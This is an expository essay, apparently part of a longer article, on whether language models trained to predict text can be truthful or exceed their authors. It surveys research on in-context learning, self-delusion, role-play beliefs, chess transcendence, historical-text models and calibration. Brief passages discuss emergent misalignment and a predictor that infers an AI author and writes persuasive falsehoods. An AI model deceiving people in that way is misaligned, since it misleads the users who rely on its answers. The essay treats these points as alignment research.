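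The test measured how the networks adjusted to the new sentence, not whether they should have accepted it. All the authors had rejected that sentence, so a sensible reader might have suspected a mistake. The networks were also trained to fill in blanks, and their language had no synonyms or ambiguity, so it is unclear how much the result applies to large models trained on English.

### Evidence about the document and evidence about the world

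An assistant usually receives new information through the prompt, without further training. If a prompt contains "France: Paris. Japan: Tokyo. Brazil:", the model has to infer whether the list gives capitals, in which case the next word is "Brasília", or largest cities, in which case it is "São Paulo". Adding "Australia: Canberra" shows that the list gives capitals, because Canberra is Australia's capital but not its largest city. Learning from examples in a prompt is called in-context learning.

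*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) treats in-context learning as inference about a hidden concept, here the type of list. In its model of the training text, which *Position* (2024) sets out in detail, a source chooses a concept at random and generates a whole document from it. Each concept is a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between unseen states and produces a token at each one. Xie and colleagues show that in-context learning occurs when the training text is a mixture of such processes. The formula is the same as for the earlier mixture of authors, with concepts in place of authors. A concept can be anything hidden that helps to predict the text, and *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) gives examples ranging from a writing style to the numbers behind a statistical task.

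So the posterior is about which kind of document this is, and it can be very different from a posterior about the world. Suppose a text begins with the discovery of the butler's fingerprints on a murder weapon. Before this clue, the chance that the butler did it is 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4. If such fingerprints turn up four times as often in real investigations when the butler is guilty, the odds become even and the probability of guilt rises to 50 percent. If detective novelists put this clue in the first chapter four times as often when the butler is innocent, the odds fall to 1 to 16 and the probability of guilt to about 6 percent.

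Both answers follow Bayes' rule. An answer of 6 percent is correct for what the last chapter will reveal, and 50 percent is correct for a real butler. A predictor that considered a novel and a police file equally likely after reading the sentence would answer 28 percent, which is wrong for both. A detective who pasted real case notes into the prompt would get bad advice if the notes read like fiction. Showing that a model performs Bayesian inference in context doesn't establish that it is weighing evidence about the user's actual question.

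A model might also fail to follow Bayes' rule at all. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) examines this possibility using martingales, quantities whose expected future value equals their present value. Suppose you consider every possible bias of a coin equally likely, then see two heads and one tail. Bayes' rule gives a probability of 3/5 for heads on the next flip. That probability would rise to 4/6 after another head and fall to 3/6 after a tail. The average of these, weighted by how likely each flip is, is 3/5 × 4/6 + 2/5 × 3/6 = 3/5, so the next flip will change your probability, but the expected change is zero.

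We can use this to check a model without knowing its prior. We could show it some flips, let it generate the next one, and record its new probability of heads. If that probability drifts upward on average over many runs, the model isn't treating the flips as coming from one coin with a fixed but unknown bias. The check makes sense only when the order of the observations doesn't matter, which is true of coin flips but not of sentences in an argument. A model could also pass the check perfectly while mistaking real case notes for part of a novel.

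### A model's own words as evidence

Once a model begins its reply, its input includes text it wrote. Suppose someone asks where an obscure painter was born, and the model gives Lyon a probability of 30 percent, more than any other city, and writes "Lyon". Suppose also that authors in the training text who name a painter's birthplace are right 95 percent of the time, because they have looked it up. A predictor of P treats its own "Lyon" as if such an author had written it, so it continues as though Lyon were 95 percent certain, perhaps adding the name of a parish. But writing "Lyon" gave the model no new information about the painter, so the probability that Lyon is correct is still 30 percent.

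In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this self-delusion and explain it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert doesn't know where the prize is, so it chooses each box half the time. In the records, the opened box always contains the prize, so after choosing a box the model predicts a prize with certainty, even though the correct probability is still one half.

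The remedy is to treat the model's own words as actions. Let θ be the unknown fact, *a* what the model wrote, and *o* what it then learned from outside. The two ways of updating are:

Evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

Action: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and do(a) means that the model chose *a* without knowing θ. The second formula leaves out P(a | θ), which measures how strongly an expert's choice would have pointed to the fact. The model can still learn from what happens after its choice, but not from the choice itself.

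Ortega and colleagues illustrated the difference with five slot machines. The best machine paid out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. An expert who knew which was best chose it 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. The researchers simulated an imitator of this expert in six runs of 20 rounds, three with each formula. When the imitator treated its own choices as evidence, it settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs. In one of those, it chose the same bad machine 19 times and won five times. When it treated its choices as actions, it ended up mostly choosing the best machine in all three runs.

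The imitator gets stuck because it treats its own choices as evidence of which machine is best. The expert chooses a machine six times as often when it is the best as when it isn't, so each time the imitator chooses a machine, it multiplies the odds that the machine is best by 6. A loss divides those odds by only 3, so choosing a machine and losing still doubles them.

In conversation, the effect is smaller when the rest of the text shows more about the hidden facts. If the user has pasted in the painter's birth certificate, the model's own "Lyon" makes almost no difference. Ortega and colleagues expect the worst results when the context is ambiguous and the model can't look anything up. They add that training a new model on such replies would reinforce the errors.

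The proposed training method lets the model choose first, then compares its probabilities with what an expert would have done at that point. This requires an expert who can respond to the model's mistakes. A fixed collection of documents isn't enough, because it records what followed the expert's choices, not the model's. The problem can remain even if the collection contains every possible sequence of words, so more text alone wouldn't solve it.

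The problem disappears when the model knows everything the author knew, because the author's choice of words then gives it no new information. A predictor of Q is therefore safe if the truthful agent has the same evidence as the model, since that agent would say it wasn't sure about the painter. But if the agent has access to a library and the model doesn't, a model trained on the agent's answers would learn to state birthplaces confidently and then treat its own guesses as if it had checked them.

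### Whether small errors add up

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued that next-token prediction must go wrong in long answers because errors accumulate, as in Bachmann and Nagarajan's calculation. With a 1 percent chance of error at each token, a 100-token answer stays correct with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that later tokens cannot correct them.

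Errors in real text are unlikely to be independent. Most tokens in a sentence are easy once the model has made the difficult choice, as with the path task, so errors should be concentrated in a few places. An average of one error per 100 tokens could mean that one 100-token answer in ten contains ten errors and the other nine contain none, in which case 90 percent of the answers would be correct.

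A model may also be able to correct an error. Suppose that at each token, a correct answer has a 1 percent chance of going wrong, and an answer that has gone wrong has a 10 percent chance of being corrected. After 100 tokens, the answer has about a 9 percent chance of being wrong, compared with 63 percent if errors are permanent. The 9 percent figure barely changes for longer answers.

But if the chance of returning is only 0.1 percent, the answer is on the wrong track 61 percent of the time, almost as often as in LeCun's calculation. Self-delusion could make the chance this low, because a model that treats its own mistake as evidence is less likely to correct it. The argument therefore depends on how often models correct their mistakes, which can't be calculated from the error rate per token.

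### Beliefs while playing a role

An actor playing Aristotle can say that the Sun goes round the Earth without believing it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tests whether this is also true of language models. The researchers gave Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and the smaller Qwen 3 8B the roles of ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras. For each role, they wrote false statements that the character would have believed. One of Darwin's was that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light. They compared these statements with false ones on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

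The model took on some roles from a prompt alone, either a description of the character or up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life. It learned others through further training. The lighter version used 300 answers written in character. The heavier version, Open Character Training, trained the model to follow a written description of the character's voice and outlook, then trained it on the character's reflections about itself. For comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on many other subjects.

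They measured belief in three ways. First, a truth probe scored each statement on a scale where 0 was the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. Second, they presented a false claim as something the model had said, replied that many experts disagree, and recorded whether the model stood by the claim. Third, they asked the model a question whose answer depended on the claim. The results for Llama were as follows.

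| Training | Rise in probe score | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The lighter training changed what the model said much more than what the probe detected. The trained models said they were the character 98 percent of the time, but they usually backed down when challenged. Prompts also produced convincing characters with little change inside the model. So at least for ordinary role-play, these models behaved more like the actor than like Aristotle.

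Emergent misalignment changed the probe scores most, especially for statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people behind them. Yet the misaligned Llama gave harmful answers to open-ended questions only 6 percent of the time. The comparison with the other rows is rough, because the misaligned models were tested on different false statements.

The results of Open Character Training are harder to interpret. The model defended the character's false claims more often than the misaligned model defended its own, but its probe score rose less than half as much. The model may have learned to argue for claims that it still represented as false, or the training may have changed its beliefs in a way that the probe didn't detect.

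The scores also suggest that the probe responds to something besides truth. After the lighter training, the false statements that the characters would have believed scored 0.43 in Llama. The training had raised their score by only 0.05, so they must have scored about 0.38 before it, well above the average false statement. Many people once believed these errors, and old books repeat them. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may partly measure how likely a statement is to appear in text.

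Both models had been post-trained, which gives a model a default character to return to. Their beliefs may be stable because of that character, so the study doesn't show whether a base model's beliefs would be equally stable.

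## Predicting someone wiser than the authors of the training text

If a model can play Darwin, perhaps it can also play someone wiser than anyone who has ever lived. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, made this argument in March 2023, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether next-token prediction could ever surpass human performance. Sutskever agreed that a system that learns to predict what people do seems able only to copy them, but he said you can ask a smart enough network what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Even if no such person exists, he said, there is a good chance that the network can extrapolate how they would behave.

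Patel asked where the network would get that insight, and Sutskever said from the data of regular people. In his view, predicting text well enough requires understanding what produced it, including people's thoughts, feelings and ideas. A network that understood these could guess what someone with an unusual combination of characteristics would do. He thought this would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

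For example, suppose the training text contains many negotiators who are patient but badly informed, and many who are well informed but impatient. A network that had learned what patience and knowledge each contribute could predict someone with plenty of both, even if nobody like that had written any of the text. For this to work, learning to predict text has to teach the network how such traits affect behavior. When asked about a wise person, the network also has to use that knowledge instead of writing what ordinary authors imagine a wise person would do.

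### Why prediction can require more ability than writing

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can be harder than producing it. One of his examples is a list in which each product of two primes comes before the primes themselves. The writer only has to multiply the primes, but a predictor has to factor the product. A less artificial example is the results section of a scientific paper. The scientists read their results off an instrument, but a predictor has to work them out from the description of the experiment. A predictor can therefore keep lowering its log loss by improving, even after it has become as capable as the people who wrote the text.

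This is a good argument against the idea that a model trained on human text can't exceed human ability. However, some of these predictions are too hard for any efficient system, as Yudkowsky acknowledges for large primes. The extra ability is also used to predict what the authors wrote. A network that could predict the outcome of every experiment would still give a false result a high probability if the authors were likely to have published one.

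*Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus, compares a language model to the laws of physics. The same laws can produce many objects, and the same model can produce many characters, none of which is the model itself. On this view, what a model can learn is limited by what all the texts imply together, not by the most capable author. Suppose a harbour master records the tides by date, an astronomer records the moon's phases by date, and neither knows that the two are related. A model that predicts both records can lower its loss by finding the connection.

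### What people would write next

Beren Millidge replied in 2025 that even if a predictor had such knowledge, writing it down would often not improve its predictions. His example is the prompt "The solution to alignment is:", where alignment means the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals that people intend. Even if a network had somehow found the solution, writing it would be a bad prediction, because the web contains no solution to alignment but many people saying that the problem is unsolved.

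A cleverer prompt might imitate the start of a textbook from 2050 that explains how researchers solved the problem. Millidge suggests that text like this, if written today, might come from a discussion of how to prompt language models or from an eccentric internet forum, and neither would go on to give a real solution. The meteorology textbook in the earlier example raised the chance of a correct answer because people who understand lightning have written many such pages. No prompt can do the same here, because the training distribution has no pages by people who have solved this problem.

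Millidge argues that training a model on example questions and answers doesn't remove the difficulty. If asked how to solve alignment, the model predicts what the answerer in those examples would say, and the answerer doesn't know the solution either. The model would probably reply that alignment is a hard problem with no agreed solution, which is truthful but isn't what someone wise enough to solve it would say.

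Millidge suggests that a network might extrapolate beyond human ability at some stage of training, then lose that ability with more training as it learns more precisely what people write. Similarly, children who have learned the rule for the past tense often say "goed" until they learn that "went" is an exception.

The proof that log loss is lowest at P supports Millidge for prompts that occur in the source. After an opening that no author in the source would write, such as several pages of a genuine textbook from the future, the continuation depends on how the network generalises, which the proof doesn't determine. Sutskever's argument is therefore stronger as a claim about how a particular network might extrapolate than as a claim about perfect prediction of human text.

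### When better prediction stops helping

Millidge accepts that prediction and truth are closely related at first, since a model has to learn some arithmetic to continue "5 + 4 =" correctly. They diverge later, when the model can only improve further by predicting people's mistakes.

Suppose 95 percent of pupils on a homework site write that 7 × 8 is 56 and 5 percent write 54. A model that gives each answer a probability of 0.5 has an average log loss of 0.69. If it learns to multiply and gives 56 a probability of 0.99 and 54 a probability of 0.01, its loss falls to 0.24 and its answers become much more accurate. It can then lower its loss to 0.20 by giving the two answers probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. This makes it a better predictor, but when sampled at temperature 1, it gives the wrong answer five times as often as before.

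Millidge also doubts that text contains enough information to identify what produced it. Suppose that poor advisers in the training text ask one question before giving advice, good ones ask two, and the best ask three. If asking more questions improves the advice, someone wiser than all of them might ask five. But if the best advisers ask more because they get the hardest cases, someone wiser might find the important fact with a single question. Both explanations fit the text, but they lead to opposite predictions about the person Sutskever wants to consult.

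Even perfect Bayesian inference may leave many explanations with substantial probability, especially when the text is noisy and has many authors. A predictor trained on a fixed collection of text can't run experiments to choose between these explanations, as scientists can, for example by giving the same cases to advisers of different ability.

It can also be hard to get an answer out of a model that has the knowledge to produce it. Suppose the correct solution to a problem has a probability of one in a million after a plain prompt. To raise that to one half, a better prompt would need to supply about 20 bits of information, as much as the answers to 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions. Millidge points out that someone who could write such a prompt might almost be able to solve the problem alone. We could instead sample millions of answers, but then we would need a way to recognise the correct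 one.

### Who would have written such a text?

*Conditioning Predictive Models*, the analysis by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, describes another problem with asking for superhuman text. If a prompt rules out ordinary human authors, a good predictor will infer that something else, probably an AI system, wrote the text.

Suppose a prompt contains results far beyond anything human researchers have achieved. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that one author in 1,000 is an advanced AI system, which would write such a page with probability 0.1, while a human would do so with probability 0.000001. The odds that an AI system wrote the page are then 1 × 0.1 to 999 × 0.000001, or about 100 to 1.

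The predictor will continue the page as it expects such a system to write it. If it expects advanced AI systems to deceive people, the continuation may be brilliant, persuasive and false. Hubinger and colleagues therefore favor prompts that make a capable human the most likely author. Such prompts may still produce better work than anyone has done, for example by describing excellent researchers who had many more years to work on a problem. But this approach gives up on getting reliable advice from someone far wiser than any human just by describing them.

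Conditioning on the finished answer being true would avoid having to guess about authors, but the earlier results showed that it can take far too much computation.

### What Sutskever said in 2025

Sutskever's 2023 claim depended on the network being "smart enough". In Patel's second interview, *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he said that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does really well. He said the second student will probably have the better career, but that models are more like the first. He also doubted that a 100-fold increase in scale would transform everything.

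Another of Sutskever's examples bears on wisdom. He had read about a person whose brain damage removed all emotion. The person could still speak well and solve puzzles, but took hours to decide which socks to wear and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever thought that emotions might act as a value function, which estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. Patel suggested that models might learn one implicitly from the prediction stage of training, and Sutskever said this was possible but not obvious.

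These remarks make it less likely that the models of 2025 could do what Sutskever had described. To extrapolate to a wiser person, a model has to generalise beyond its examples, and he said these models do that badly. The remarks don't contradict his 2023 argument, which concerned a network that had learned to predict extremely well.

### Playing better chess than the players

Chess can be used to test whether a predictor can outperform the people it learned from, because ratings measure how well both play. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict written records of games from the chess site Lichess. The models received no rules, pictures of the board or ratings. Three models were trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. The researchers estimated each model's rating from 300 games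 against Stockfish, a chess program that can play at several levels.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

The low temperature was essential. Zhang and colleagues proved that in their setting, a perfect predictor sampled at temperature 1 can't outperform the best player in its training data, because its expected score is an average of the players' scores, as with the earlier mixture of authors. At a low enough temperature, the predictor outperforms every player if and only if always choosing its most likely move would do so.

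The next table shows when this works. In both rows, 40 percent of players choose the best move.

| What the other 60% of players choose | Best move at temperature 1 | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six other moves, 10% each | 40% | 73% | 100% |
| One blunder, 45%; three other moves, 5% each | 40% | 43% | 0% |

Scattered errors lose the vote, as in the earlier examples, but a shared blunder can win even when most players avoid it.

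These figures treat each move as one token, but the models in the experiment wrote moves one character at a time. At temperature zero, such a model can miss the most common move, just as a predictor can miss the most common answer when authors begin it with different words. The theorem doesn't cover this because it treats the whole output as a single choice.

Lowering the temperature helped most in a few positions. In games played by the model trained on players rated up to 1000, the lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than 5 points in some positions. The model chose Stockfish's preferred move 29.6 percent of the time at temperature 0.001 and 22.6 percent at temperature 1. These results fit the idea that weaker players often play reasonably until they blunder at an important moment, and that different players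 blunder in different ways.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model trained on players rated up to 1500 failed to surpass them because those players' choices varied less. They confirmed that moves in common positions varied less in games with a higher rating limit. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because they compared only three limits. They also found that lower temperatures improved several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages, but they didn't compare those models with the people who wrote the training text.

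The theorem assumes that data is unlimited and that every player is equally likely to have chosen the move in any given position. Zhang and colleagues add that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not. The experiment also doesn't test Sutskever's proposal, because nobody asked the models to imitate a stronger player. The models played better because lowering the temperature removed many of the players' individual mistakes.

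### Combining what separate authors know

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained language models on text from simulated authors who each knew part of a database of facts. The database had the structure of a real one, but its people and places were invented. With 100 authors who each had only 20 percent of the facts right and made independent mistakes, a model at temperature zero answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly.

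A model can also outperform everyone who wrote its training text when experts write most of the text on their own subjects. Suppose a lawyer correctly answers 90 percent of legal questions and 20 percent of cryptography questions, and a cryptographer does the reverse. On a test split equally between the subjects, each scores 55 percent. If each writes 90 percent of the text on their own subject, a predictor scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 83 percent, even at temperature 1. This doesn't contradict the chess theorem, which assumes that every author is equally likely to answer each question. If the lawyer and the cryptographer each wrote half the text on both subjects, the predictor would score only 55 percent at temperature 1.

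In the simulations, Abreu and colleagues found that a model could be almost perfectly accurate when each author knew only 1 or 10 percent of the facts, if there were enough authors and they wrote mostly about what they knew. A model can thus avoid a misconception that non-experts share if experts write more about the subject than non-experts do. Experts may write more about contract law, but this is less likely for subjects on which everyone has an opinion.

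The hardest test used questions that no single author could answer. Suppose one author knows which country a composer comes from, and another knows that country's capital. To name the capital of the composer's country, a model must combine the two facts. Abreu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on separate facts and on 80,000 combined facts that individual authors knew. It learned nearly all the separate facts but correctly answered only 34 percent of the questions that combined facts from different authors. Simple shortcuts, such as giving the most common answer of the right type, scored 20 percent.

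Stating the separate facts in more varied ways raised the score to 37 percent, and letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it above 60 percent. Once the model has written the name of the country, some author could answer the remaining question. Written reasoning therefore helps a predictor use knowledge it already has but often can't combine in a single step.

This is evidence for a modest version of Janus's claim, because the texts together implied answers that no author knew. Millidge also accepts that new knowledge can come from combining existing knowledge, although he wrote in 2025 that language models were surprisingly poor at it. The experiment was favorable to the model because the authors made no mistakes in this part and the training text included many examples of the same kind of combination. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework doesn't cover the discovery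 of new skills.

### Models that have read only old text

We can also use historical text to test whether a predictor can go beyond the people who wrote its training text, because we know what was discovered later. Developers have trained several models only on text from before a chosen date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918 and describes others, including Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoff dates from 1913 to 1946.

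In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. They propose asking whether such models can arrive at later discoveries and inventions, and repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

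Their early results are much more modest. They gave old-text models several examples of programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked them to write new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem. The models solved a few, and larger models solved more. All the correct programs were either one line long or small changes to the examples. In the best case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This suggests some grasp of how to reverse an operation, although the model had the encoding function to work from.

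The old-text models have also shown little foresight about events. Levine and colleagues measured how much probability talkie gave to short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. It gave lower probability to events after its cutoff, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, found a similar pattern with 2,344 events and several historical models, while a modern Llama model gave about the same probability to events from all periods. This is a weak test of wisdom, since even a very wise person in 1913 could not have predicted most of the century's events. A better test would be predicting discoveries that someone could have worked out from evidence available at the time.

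A discovery would be hard to verify because later facts can leak into the training text, for example through a modern introduction to an old book. Levine and colleagues found that talkie had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Post-training can also introduce modern ideas. Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this by using replies made almost entirely of words from the historical documents.

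If talkie failed to discover something, the failure would also be hard to interpret, because a larger model trained on cleaner text might still succeed. These models are small by current standards, and errors in scanned text make them learn less efficiently. Levine and colleagues compared models trained on the same old texts and found that the one trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30 percent as efficiently as the one trained on human transcriptions.

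These models are good at predicting text from their own period. *Chronologic* (2026) tested the probabilities that models gave to possible answers from historical texts, and talkie's base model did best in every category. Some models trained mainly on recent text did worse than chance because they gave modern-sounding wrong answers higher probabilities than authentic ones. Predicting a period's text well is useful to a historian, but an ideal predictor of text from 1913 would also reproduce the errors that writers shared at the time.

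Researchers could use such errors to test Sutskever's proposal fairly directly. They could choose questions that most experts in 1913 got wrong even though the evidence already pointed to the right answer. They could then ask a model trained on earlier text what an exceptionally wise scientist would conclude, and separately what most scientists believe. If the first set of answers were consistently closer to what we know now, and no later text had leaked into the training data, the model would have extrapolated to someone wiser than the people who wrote its training text.

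### What has to come from elsewhere

The gains with the best evidence so far, such as those from cancelling independent errors and combining separate facts, all depend on information already in the text. Prediction can produce these gains with a suitable sampling temperature or written reasoning, but doesn't guarantee them. If the text doesn't settle a question, such as whether an untested drug is safe, someone has to make a new observation.

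Shared errors are harder to classify, because the text may contain evidence against them that most authors ignore. A model might be able to combine this evidence and work out the truth, but getting it to write that conclusion instead of the authors' requires a different source of text or a reward for being right.

Extrapolating to greater wisdom also requires a standard for what counts as wiser. In chess, the standard is winning. In a quarrel over an inheritance, the text may show which advice people admired, but a model that extrapolated from this could become better at earning admiration without giving better advice.

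## Changing the text or the reward the model learns from

Training on prediction alone pushes a model toward the corpus distribution, P. To move it toward the truthful-agent distribution, Q, developers can change the text or reward something other than predicting text. Both approaches need a source of information about what is true, such as measurements, trusted labels or the outcomes of real events.

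### Separating "someone wrote it" from "it is true"

Deleting false sentences from the training text requires knowing which ones are false. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose keeping them but rewriting them as statements about what someone wrote. For example, "Someone wrote that lightning never strikes the same place twice" is true, even though the proverb is false.

The idea is part of a design called Scientist AI, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed as a safer alternative to AI systems that pursue goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the data format and the training in more detail. For lightning, the format would look roughly like this.

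| Source | How the data represent it |
|---|---|
| A web page repeats the proverb | "This author wrote, on this date, that lightning never strikes the same place twice" |
| A lightning detector keeps a log | "Lightning struck this mast on 3 June and on 9 July" |
| Nobody has settled the matter | "Lightning never strikes the same place twice", as a hypothesis whose probability the model must estimate |

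Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements enter the data as facts. Nearly everything else enters as a claim that somebody made.

The trained model, called the Predictor, takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. For each claim in the data, training requires the Predictor to include the claim's truth among the possible reasons the author made it. A second component, the Explainer, generates other hidden reasons, such as "authors copy this proverb from one another". The training target is the Bayesian posterior given all the data.

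Suppose the Predictor starts with even odds on the proverb, and that people would be twice as likely to repeat it if it were true. Because people copy it from one another, a thousand repetitions count for little more than one, and the odds rise to about 2 to 1. If a log showing two strikes on one mast is 100 times as likely when the proverb is false, the odds then fall to about 1 to 50, or about 2 percent. The same model can still give a 60 percent probability to the statement "the next web author will write 'No'", because that statement is about what people write, not whether the proverb is true.

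Bengio and colleagues make two claims for this design. The first concerns accuracy: with enough computation, the Predictor's probabilities approach the posterior, and it rarely gives a confident answer where the posterior is unsure. The posterior can still be wrong if the data are poor. The second concerns safety. Training uses a fixed dataset and never rewards the Predictor for what its answers bring about, so it has no direct incentive to steer events. They call a Predictor dangerous if it would cause a specified serious harm with a probability above a set threshold, even when a safety check screens its outputs. They prove that

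probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those with the same loss before training, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The inequality is little more than arithmetic, so the argument depends on C and R being small. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect this (causing such a harm would take many coordinated errors, and nothing in training selects for them), but the theorem doesn't establish it.

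A more basic objection is that the model could learn to treat "X is true" as "most people believe X". On subjects without direct measurements, that reading would explain the recorded claims just as well. Bengio and colleagues assume that the model will usually favor real facts, because one fact can explain what many different sources say, and that it will carry the distinction between truth and common belief over from science to other subjects. They say experiments must check both assumptions, which look weakest when everyone shares an error that no measurement contradicts.

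Much of the design also remains to be worked out. Bengio and colleagues specify what the program that sorts facts from claims must do, but don't provide it. If that program recorded a faked measurement as a fact, the Predictor would treat that measurement as true. Exact posteriors are usually intractable, so a real Predictor could only approximate them.

### Learning from a truthful teacher

Developers often train one model (the student) on text written by another (the teacher), which is called distillation. If the teacher's replies followed Q, a student trained only to predict them would also approach Q.

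The student learns only from the teacher's replies. If the teacher looks up facts without saying so, the student learns to sound just as sure without having those facts. The student would learn more from a teacher that wrote "I looked this up" or gave odds when it was unsure.

The student also learns the teacher's mistakes. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge ten times whether each answer to a TruthfulQA question was correct, and used the majority judgment as the label. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on these labels. It judged new answers correctly 81.9 percent of the time, compared with 92.0 percent when trained on the benchmark's own labels instead, so the teacher's labels limited its accuracy. Distillation can therefore pass truthfulness from one model to another, but the first truthful model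 has to become truthful some other way.

### What rewards do to calibration

Developers can reward correct answers instead of changing the text. In mathematics and programming, a program can check the answers, so the information about which ones are correct comes from that program. This training can make a model more accurate but its probabilities less informative.

Suppose a model gives one answer a 60 percent probability and another 40 percent, and these match the chances that each is right. If it samples its answers from these probabilities, it is right 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If it always gives the first answer, it is right 60 percent of the time, so a reward for correctness favors putting all the probability there. Measured from its samples, the model's confidence would then be 100 percent, but its accuracy would be 60 percent. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026)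 notes that in practice, training with such a reward can put much of a model's probability on single outputs.

Several measurements fit this account. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measured confidence by sampling a model's answers and grouping those with the same meaning. Base models were well calibrated, although nobody had trained them to be. Using rewards to train models to follow instructions systematically broke this calibration, as did letting them reason before answering. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems. Its accuracy improved, but a measure of its overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

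A different reward can avoid the damage. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence, q, along with its answer. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between q and that 1 or 0. This squared difference is called the Brier score. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

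p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so the model does best by reporting its confidence honestly. The expected reward is then p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. If the penalty were log loss instead, the model could do better by being wrong on purpose. An answer that is certainly wrong, given with zero confidence, would earn 0, while an answer with an even chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − ln 2 on average, or about −0.19.

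Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. They then tested it on new questions of this kind and on six other question sets. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right.

| Training | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
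|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correct answers and accurate confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

So correctness training doesn't always worsen the calibration of a model's stated confidence. On the training task, the model grew more accurate, which brought its accuracy closer to its high confidence. On other tasks, its accuracy barely improved and its calibration became worse. Adding the Brier penalty barely reduced accuracy and improved calibration on both the training task and the others, although an error of 0.21 is still large. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) identifies another source of error in models trained to follow instructions, which are overconfident specifically when they judge their own answers.

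Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) found in *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* that correctness training for programming and translation also makes models worse at predicting ordinary text. They treat this as damage, and for their purposes it is. But log loss on ordinary text would also rise if a model stopped repeating the proverb about lightning, so we can't use it to tell whether a model has become less truthful. Their alternative rewards a model for writing text whose overall statistics match those of real text. Models trained this way did as well on programming tests as models given correctness training, without using a checker, and they predicted real text better. The method's ideal result is still the distribution of the training data, so it is a better way to reach P and doesn't change the target.

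### Rewarding thought before each token

Two recent methods reward reasoning during the prediction stage itself. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), a model writes out a chain of thought before predicting the next token of an ordinary document. It receives a reward if its prediction matches the token in the document and nothing otherwise. *RLP* (2025) rewards the improvement that the reasoning brings:

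reward = ln P(next token | text and reasoning) − ln P(next token | text)

If reasoning raises the probability of the actual next token from 0.40 to 0.60, the reward is ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

These methods address the problem of steps missing from ordinary text by letting the model try out its own steps and keep those that lead to better predictions. *RLP* reports its largest gains on tests that need a lot of reasoning, including competition mathematics, and the gains remained after post-training.

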